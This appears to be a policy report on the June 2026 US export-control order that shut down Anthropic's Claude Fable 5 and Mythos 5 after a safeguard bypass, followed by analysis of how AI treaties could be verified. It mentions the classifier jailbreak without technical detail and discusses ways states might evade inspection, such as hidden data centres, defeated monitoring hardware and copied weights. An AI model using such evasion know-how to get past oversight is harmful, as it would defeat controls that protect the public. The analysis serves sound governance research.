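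On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange with Fable 5 and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

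This let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to everyone, but only the safeguards kept the public from using the hacking skills the company had withheld in April. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The company did not think any developer could prevent every narrower jailbreak.

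### The letter of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and supplies it with computing power.

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was fairly simple and that other models could do the same things, but officials insisted that it unlocked dangerous abilities. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable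 5 by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter. The licence requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, but exempted permanent residents. Under a rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as sending it to that person's home country.

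The Commerce Department calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. It privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one, and it takes effect at once. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but an order against all foreigners was new.

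Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and so could not comply selectively. Many people also reach a model indirectly, for example through a company's sales software that sends requests to Fable 5 on behalf of employees in a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that this kind of automatic use might also break the rules. Banks check their customers' identities, so a nationality check is possible, but Anthropic could hardly have set one up in an evening for a model it said was available to hundreds of millions of people.

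If the Anthropic source is right, officials had demanded the same thing at lunchtime. The United States had no general law that let the government take an unsafe AI model off the market. It did have export controls, so the government responded to a dispute about the product's safety with an order about its users' nationality.

### Disputed reasons for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown the government the bypass, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played down the risk and refused to fix it, so the government reluctantly turned to export controls. White House officials told Politico they had acted only "after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

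Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It had since given the same tasks to other models, and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

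These tests are strong evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but they do not settle whether officials were right to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans, so anyone who had just seen one safeguard fail had reason to ask what else might get through. The bypass also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and had many of those safeguards removed on purpose.

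Concerns about who had access to Mythos fit that part of the order better. Days before the letter, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, over alleged ties to China. Anthropic had just admitted the company to Project Glasswing and removed it immediately, according to WIRED's reporting as summarised by Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. It had seven employees there and earned about $1.9 million in the country in 2024, so the concern was apparently about its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese investments. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received access in the same expansion of the project. Anthropic had complied with the request, and the White House had not threatened export controls at that point, so this episode alone does not explain the order well.

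Albergotti reported another possible cause: the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The report relies on one anonymous source, and it was unclear which group was involved or how it had gained access. Anthropic, which forbids use of its products in China, said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls. If Chinese access was the main worry, officials had little reason to keep it from Anthropic, which could have investigated. This suspicion and the concern about SK Telecom may be two versions of the same story.

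The government and Anthropic were already in court. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and in February it designated the company a "supply chain risk". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, which made the order look more like a punishment.

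Hegseth's remark shows that he was pleased with the order, but it does not show that he caused it. The government also lifted the order after 18 days, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to hurt the company. The quarrel may still have mattered indirectly, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic had less reason to believe its claim that the bypass was minor. The bypass is the best-supported trigger, since Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks working on it. Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, thinks the public may never know which of these was decisive.

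### How the government lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Both the organisations and Anthropic could give their foreign employees access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline. The government had cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it trusted the approved organisations more than the safeguards.

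Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June. According to his letter, as Baran reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, tell the government about malicious use of the two models, and work with it on how to release these and future models. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

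Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the tests, and a share of its computing power for government research. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's experts did not think the original safeguards were weak in general, though they could still have had a serious flaw.

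*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, draws a different lesson from the reversal, arguing that the ban was hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere. This probably added to the pressure on officials, but Lutnick did not give it as a reason. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that accounts of the politics behind the decision are mostly analysis. It is on record, however, that the government got a set of promises that no law had required Anthropic to make.

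An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary system under which developers would show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the system, according to S&P Global (2026). After the events of June, other companies are unlikely to see it as entirely voluntary.

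### Foreign users

Foreign businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work in its first three days lost access without warning and had nobody to complain to, though they could still use Anthropic's older models. Two days later, Kohli's *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) argued in India for sovereign AI, meaning models that a country controls itself. European politicians renewed similar demands, and one reaction in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) called the shutdown "a wake-up call". Allied organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their systems also lost access to it, so the order temporarily weakened some of the defences it was meant to protect.

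Froman writes that foreign users must now choose between building on American models, which they might lose at any time, and building on less capable domestic and open-weight ones, mostly Chinese. The US government has been urging its allies to adopt American AI, and the order gave them a reason to hesitate.

Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be seen as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, since it may have been a response, good or bad, to a real security problem. He is probably right about the motive, as American customers also lost the models. But a hospital or bank in Europe has to plan for losing a service, whatever the reason, and the June order showed that this could happen within hours.

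### Is using a model an export?

A customer in France typed a question and got an answer, but Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had sent the customer a file of the weights, the government would have had a fairly ordinary export case.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers found this novel. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power.

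Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously justifies a ban that covers a Canadian lawyer or a Korean engineer. The second fits the government's concern that foreign spies might exploit a hacking tool, but Lutnick did not say how they would do so.

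Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might argue in reply that access does in some sense release the technology, because a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy much of the model's skill from its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay answers with an older distinction in the rules. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's readable source code counts as a deemed export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can work back from the program to the code. It would be odd to treat the slow extraction of a model's abilities more strictly than the release of a finished program.

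Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating the answers themselves as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking some answers, but to justify blocking all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed. He finds the legal theory plausible but wants Congress to replace it with a proper licensing law.

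### Does export control suit software?

Export controls on software and data have "fared far worse" than those on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). The encryption case supports this. Software is harder to control because a seller can send a copy abroad in seconds and keep the original, whereas customs officers can stop a centrifuge at a port and force the buyer to find another.

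However, Fable 5 was easier to control than a centrifuge or PGP in one important way. Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in about five hours, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is more like a service than a product. In June, export control failed to distinguish one user from another, which it does quite well for machine tools. It would have failed far more completely against an open-weight model or stolen weights, for the same reasons it failed against PGP.

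William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls under Clinton, is more worried about substitutes. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* he argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology, as happened with satellites, night-vision equipment and encryption. He also thinks that uncontrolled access to powerful AI is dangerous and that no technical fix will be permanent. He recommends that the United States "run faster", which would not make the technology safer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also doubt that export controls can stop the spread of frontier AI, but would regulate it more at home. Domestic regulation fits the events of June better, since the bypass would have been just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal.

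### The June order beside the older cases

| | Legal basis | Evidence the government gave | How a company or citizen could object | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Acts, 1946 and 1954 | Laws written for atomic energy | None needed for ownership; testimony to a judge in the 1979 magazine case | Claims for compensation; the courts | None; a UN authority was under discussion in 1946 |
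| Encryption controls, 1990s | General laws on exporting arms and, later, commercial goods | Mostly classified | The courts, where Bernstein won twice | None with binding powers; allies coordinated their rules |
| Inspection of chemical plants, since 1997 | A treaty and national laws | Inspectors share their findings with the plant | Managed access; in the US, officials may need a warrant | OPCW |
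| Anthropic order, June 2026 | General export law, applied by private letter | Verbal, to the company | A licence application; a lawsuit on narrow grounds | None |

The Atomic Energy Act was far harsher than the June order, since it abolished private ownership of fissionable material, the main ingredient of nuclear technology. But Congress had debated the Act for months and anyone could read it, whereas one department issued the June order on its own. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, because that procedure applies to licences, not to "is informed" letters. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

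The need for speed is a fair defence of the letter, since a public process lasting months would have been useless if the bypass had been as serious as Sacks said. That justifies acting first and explaining soon afterwards, but the government never really explained itself. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office). They asked what tests the department had run, whether other models could do the same things and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A month later Kessler would say only that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

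Anthropic could have sued but negotiated instead. Congress has exempted export controls from the law that people normally use to challenge government agencies, so a company has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had no authority to issue the order. The government lifted the order a week later. A company that depends on the department's goodwill for its next release has good reason to settle, so the courts may have few chances to rule on whether such orders are legal.

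Better domestic procedures would still give foreigners no say. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Three days after the launch, the United States reversed its position, and British users lost the model too. No treaty required the United States to show Britain its evidence or gave Britain a forum to contest it.

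## What could be inspected, counted or deleted at an AI developer

In June 2026 anyone could see that Anthropic had obeyed the US order, because its two models became unavailable. Compliance with a lasting limit on AI development would be much harder to check. A developer could appear to comply while secretly training a forbidden model on the same chips it used for permitted work, or on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

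### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

Almost every technology that governments have tried to limit is dual use, so Vaynman and Volpe looked for other reasons why some limits succeeded and others failed. They compared 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

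When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to get closer to tell them apart. If the technology is also widespread, they will see many things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as other weapons or a company's trade secrets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. Governments have accepted close inspection of isolated technologies and distant observation of widespread ones. Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements almost always failed when a technology was widespread and also needed close inspection, a combination they call the "dead zone".

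A technology can become easier or harder to supervise over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted inspectors to tell them apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres, so satellites could distinguish them, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspectors. Satellites themselves became harder to supervise. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets kept asking to put the US Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. By the 1980s the American armed forces relied so heavily on satellites that the government would not risk letting inspectors see them, and three rounds of talks failed.

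| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do armed forces and industry use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Yes | For a few tasks | Limits, checked by satellite and later also by inspectors |
| Production of fissile material | Barely | For a few tasks | Close inspection |
| Chemical technology | Barely | Few military tasks, but a huge industry | A ban, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
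| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | Barely | Very widely | A ban without inspectors |
| AI, as Vaynman and Volpe forecast it | Barely | Ever more widely | No workable limits on military AI |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone, and suggest that governments limit how states use it instead of what they possess. Their forecast is convincing for an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. It applies less well to a limit on the size of training runs, because an oversized run would break the rule whatever its purpose. The consultants of 1946 also chose a rule that ignored purpose when they proposed outlawing every national uranium mine. Such a rule solves only half the problem, because inspectors would still be working inside data centres that also serve banks, hospitals and armies.

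### Chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips, training data, algorithms, researchers, electricity and water as things an inspectorate might count. It finds high-end AI chips the best candidate because they have few other uses and take up a lot of space in large numbers. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have too many other uses.

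AI chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Three companies make the special memory these processors need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If a factory refused inspection, its suppliers could stop providing equipment. A secret factory for leading chips is not feasible today, though one for simpler chips might be later.

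The chips that already exist are harder to control. Researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a specific building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A government that expected an agreement could also buy chips early and hide them, so the first inventory would matter most, as it did with South Africa's uranium.

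Chips are in some ways easier to supervise than fissile material. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas some fissile material gets stuck in a plant's pipes, where it is hard to measure. A hidden stock of chips also loses value as newer ones appear, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. But hidden chips can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. Possessing chips also reveals much less about the owner's intentions than possessing weapons-grade uranium, because every ordinary AI company needs chips.

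### Data centres

Inspecting the known sites would be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number has probably grown since. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament.

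At each site, inspectors could watch the gates and point cameras at the racks to make sure nobody removed, added or altered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible and less than two years away. American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile plants in much the same way.

Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites. Satellites can search without the host's permission, and the main clue is cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and an array of cooling towers stands out on such a small building. In one test, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hotel or supermarket. Utility records help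 with large sites, but a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as that container.

These results come from buildings whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, including servers and networking.

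Teague and colleagues also looked at whether a state could put such a site on the seabed. Power and cooling would be fairly easy, and heat sensors would probably not detect it. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and fixing many of the faults in a large cluster requires someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Building the site would also require pressure hulls and cable-laying ships, which other governments could track. They therefore think a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or inside something that looks like a factory.

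An inspector who had located every data center and identified its owner might still not know which developer was training a model there. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret deals, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

### How many chips a secret run would need

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed. The run would then take:

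**10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days**

A developer would need about 290,000 chips to finish in 100 days. With only 100,000 hidden chips, it would need about 290 days. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which the research group Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre by computing power, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and could finish in about 26 days.

Nuclear inspectors look for a missing weight of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium. AI inspectors would need to look for missing chips and also consider how long those chips had been running. The IAEA tries to detect a theft of separated plutonium within about a month, whereas AI inspectors would have more than nine months to find the 100,000 chips before the run ended. But small errors in the inventory would still matter. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips were missing from the inventory, and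 each missing chip was as fast as an H100, together they could complete the run in about 143 days.

Better algorithms would lower all these numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with fewer operations. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would make the rule harder to enforce.

| Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power for those chips, at 1.5 kW each | Time on 10,000 hidden chips |
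|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 430 MW | About 8 years |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 43 MW | 290 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 29 days |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 3 days |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 MW, which falls between the second and third rows. A site near that limit, with 10,000 chips, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. It could match today's 10²⁷-operation run in the same time once algorithms had become 29 times more efficient. That would take nearly five years if the compute needed halved every year, and about three if it fell to a third each year. Faster chips would shorten that time.

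Some proposals would already apply near the bottom of the table. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Three containers of chips could complete a run of that size in 100 days. The treaty would also require inspectors to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors might manage this for chips they had tracked from the factory, but they would have little hope of finding a few hundred that had gone missing before tracking began.

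How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments want to stop anyone from getting far ahead, a hidden site that slowly reproduces old models is a minor problem. If they want to prevent anyone from having a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, they have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually inspectors will not be able to enforce it.

### Training runs at declared sites

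Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to find out what the chips were doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions with an existing model or train a forbidden new one. The draft treaty would slow the connections between chips so that they could run a model but not train a large one. This relies on chips normally exchanging far more data during training. But researchers are developing ways to train over slow connections, and in some kinds of post-training the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

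Baker and colleagues describe a more general check. The developer records the code and data it used, saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record so that it cannot later change the records undetected. The inspectors then repeat random stretches of the run on a small set of computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. If a developer has faked 1% of the stretches, inspectors who repeat 300 of them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

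The results may not match even if no one has cheated, because computers round off numbers, and adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Baker and colleagues think developers could mostly avoid this when running a finished model, for example by using whole numbers, but inspectors would have to learn how much difference to tolerate.

Random checks can show that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. To look for undeclared work, inspectors could use power meters and other sensors to estimate the site's total output and compare it with the declared total. Undeclared work could still go undetected within the estimate's margin of error, as diverted material could at a plutonium plant. If the estimate for Colossus 2 were uncertain by 5%, that margin would equal the output of about 55,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations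 in less than eight weeks.

All this would bring inspectors close to a company's most valuable secrets. The trusted computers would need the developer's code, data and weights to repeat its work, though they could report only whether the work had passed. American, Russian and IAEA experts designed a similar test for nuclear warheads, but nobody ever used it.

Neither side would trust chips that the other might have tampered with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate security processor that keeps records of a chip's work inside a sealed case and erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. The same review quotes an earlier judgement that using hardware to enforce rules remotely is "highly speculative" and "unproven". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a group of chips,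 so that the two sides would not need a processor they both trusted. This could help inspectors check a declared site but not find a hidden one.

Sceptics point out that a government with good engineers could probably defeat any one of these devices. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that the government would also have to avoid being noticed, and that one slip would be enough to expose it. If each attempt carried an independent 10% risk of discovery, a government that tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting caught. This is a good reason to use several imperfect checks together, but it assumes that getting caught has serious consequences, and Syria lost only its voting rights when it was caught.

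### Staff and know-how

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely more on people than on machines: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These need little new technology and could start soonest. They could also uncover hidden sites, which sensors at a declared data centre cannot detect. The West learned much of what it knew about Biopreparat from a defector.

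A large secret training run would need researchers, engineers, technicians, and people to buy the equipment. A government that wanted to defeat the monitoring devices would also need specialists in hardware security, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200 of them. Inspectors could plausibly give most of these people a private way to report a violation.

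A government could respond to interviews and whistleblowing by choosing a small, loyal team and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues admit that they do not know how well these methods would work, which depends on how many people know the secret and how well they can lie. The methods would also burden innocent staff. The consultants of 1946 disliked a system that required tracking where scientists worked, and AI researchers change jobs and countries more freely than bomb designers did.

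Know-how is even harder to control. Inspectors can ask where researchers work but cannot erase what they have learned. An improved training method that lets a firm use fewer chips may fit on a few pages. Trade secrecy slows the spread of such methods but also makes it harder for inspectors to estimate how much compute a dangerous model now requires.

### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

A government could order a developer to erase a model's weights, and inspectors could watch it wipe the drives, but they could not show that no other copy existed. In South Africa, inspectors checked for missing uranium by comparing the amount that had gone into the enrichment plants with what was left. A similar comparison would not reveal a copied model, because copying a file takes nothing from the original.

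Developers also copy models routinely. They keep backups, save versions during training, and may run the finished model on thousands of machines, some owned by other companies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill half of a 2-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. Spies may also have taken a copy. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that thieves could steal models from even the best new American data centres.

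Deletion would be more credible if the developer had confined the weights from the start. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design with strict partitions and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and says that developers could build such sites now. Another approach is to limit how fast data can leave. MIRI, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, calculates in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* that copying out a model with 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years. Over an ordinary gigabit connection it would take less than ten minutes. Inspectors would have to be present before training finished, because nobody could tell afterwards whether the developer had already made a copy.

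Even if every copy of a model were deleted, its developer would still have the code, data and staff to train it again, probably with less compute than the first time. Customers might also have saved enough of the model's answers to train an imitation by distillation. Scientists could likewise recreate smallpox if both official stocks were destroyed. The skill needed to make some American warhead materials faded, but AI developers would keep theirs because they practise it every day.

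Deleting one company's newest model would leave other companies with models nearly as good. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the deletion might delay public access to that general level of ability by no longer than that. The delay could be longer for a particular dangerous skill.

Stopping a model is much easier than destroying it. Anthropic took its two models offline within hours in June, and inspectors at a declared data centre could cut the power if everything else failed. Controlling chips would limit what someone could do with a stolen copy, because serving millions of users takes many chips. It would not prevent small-scale use, which may be all that a criminal needs. Erasing every copy also destroys evidence, as inspectors in Iraq discovered after blowing up buildings. Anyone who later wanted to find out what a model had been capable of would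 need a copy to test.

### Baker's case for optimism

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker considers each likely obstacle to inspecting AI chips and asks whether governments accepted something as difficult in a nuclear agreement that worked. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, and later led the study of the six methods.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Under the New START treaty of 2010, crews opened the tips of missiles and put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections,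 or less. Governments disliked intrusive nuclear inspections at first. The IAEA began with small research reactors and gained wider powers as countries got used to being inspected.

Baker's conclusion holds only if engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and governments set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a somewhat more confident conclusion, that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, although some would need major investment. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, and expected that cheats could bypass the devices on and near the chips until researchers had made substantial progress.

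*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has far more uses, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear method would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of studying the nuclear cases, but it does not show that their methods would work for AI.

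In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, support arms control for military AI but doubt that anyone can verify it yet. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. For example, the Soviet SS-20 missile was banned and the SS-25 was not, but the two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will do something harmful. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

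Fujimoto and Benz's objection holds for judging a model's behaviour, but it has less force against a limit on training compute, because chips and electricity are physical and inspectors can measure both. An agreement could therefore limit training compute well before anyone could certify that a model was safe. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

Nuclear safeguards also have a weaker record with hidden sites than with declared ones. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the ordinary safeguards missed, and few states have tested whether the Additional Protocol does better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of AI chips to fail first at hidden sites too.

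Baker hopes that a limited system for AI could grow after a scare, as nuclear inspection did after the discoveries in Iraq. Iraq had not finished its bomb when the inspectors learned what they had missed. If inspectors found a hidden data centre a month after an AI training run ended there, they could seize the chips, but the owner might already have copied the weights elsewhere.

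## The political conditions behind past agreements, and whether AI meets them

Baker's hope that AI inspection would grow after a scare reflects a common belief that governments accept arms control once a disaster has frightened them. Researchers have suggested other conditions. Governments may give up only what they value little. Agreement may be easier when few states hold the technology, when rivals can badly hurt each other, or when they see the same danger. Limits may also become acceptable once extra capability stops bringing much advantage.

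| | Atomic energy, 1946 | NPT, 1968 | Biological ban, 1972 | Chemical ban, 1993 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The same, and a near miss over Cuba in 1962 | None that drove the treaty | Gas in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq war | None on that scale |
| Low value of what states give up | No | Yes for most members; five kept their bombs | Yes | Yes for most | No |
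| Few holders | One | Five | Several | Several with stocks, many with the industry | A few firms, mostly in two countries; others months behind |
| Mutual vulnerability | No | Yes, between the superpowers | Yes, through nuclear weapons | Yes, through nuclear weapons | Disputed |
| Shared view of the danger | Weak | Strong about further spread | In words; the Soviet Union then expanded its programme | Fairly strong | In words |
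| Little gain from more capability | No | In theory | Little gain at any level | Little gain at any level | No sign of it |
| Result | No agreement | Treaty with inspectors | Treaty without inspectors | Treaty with inspectors | Talks |

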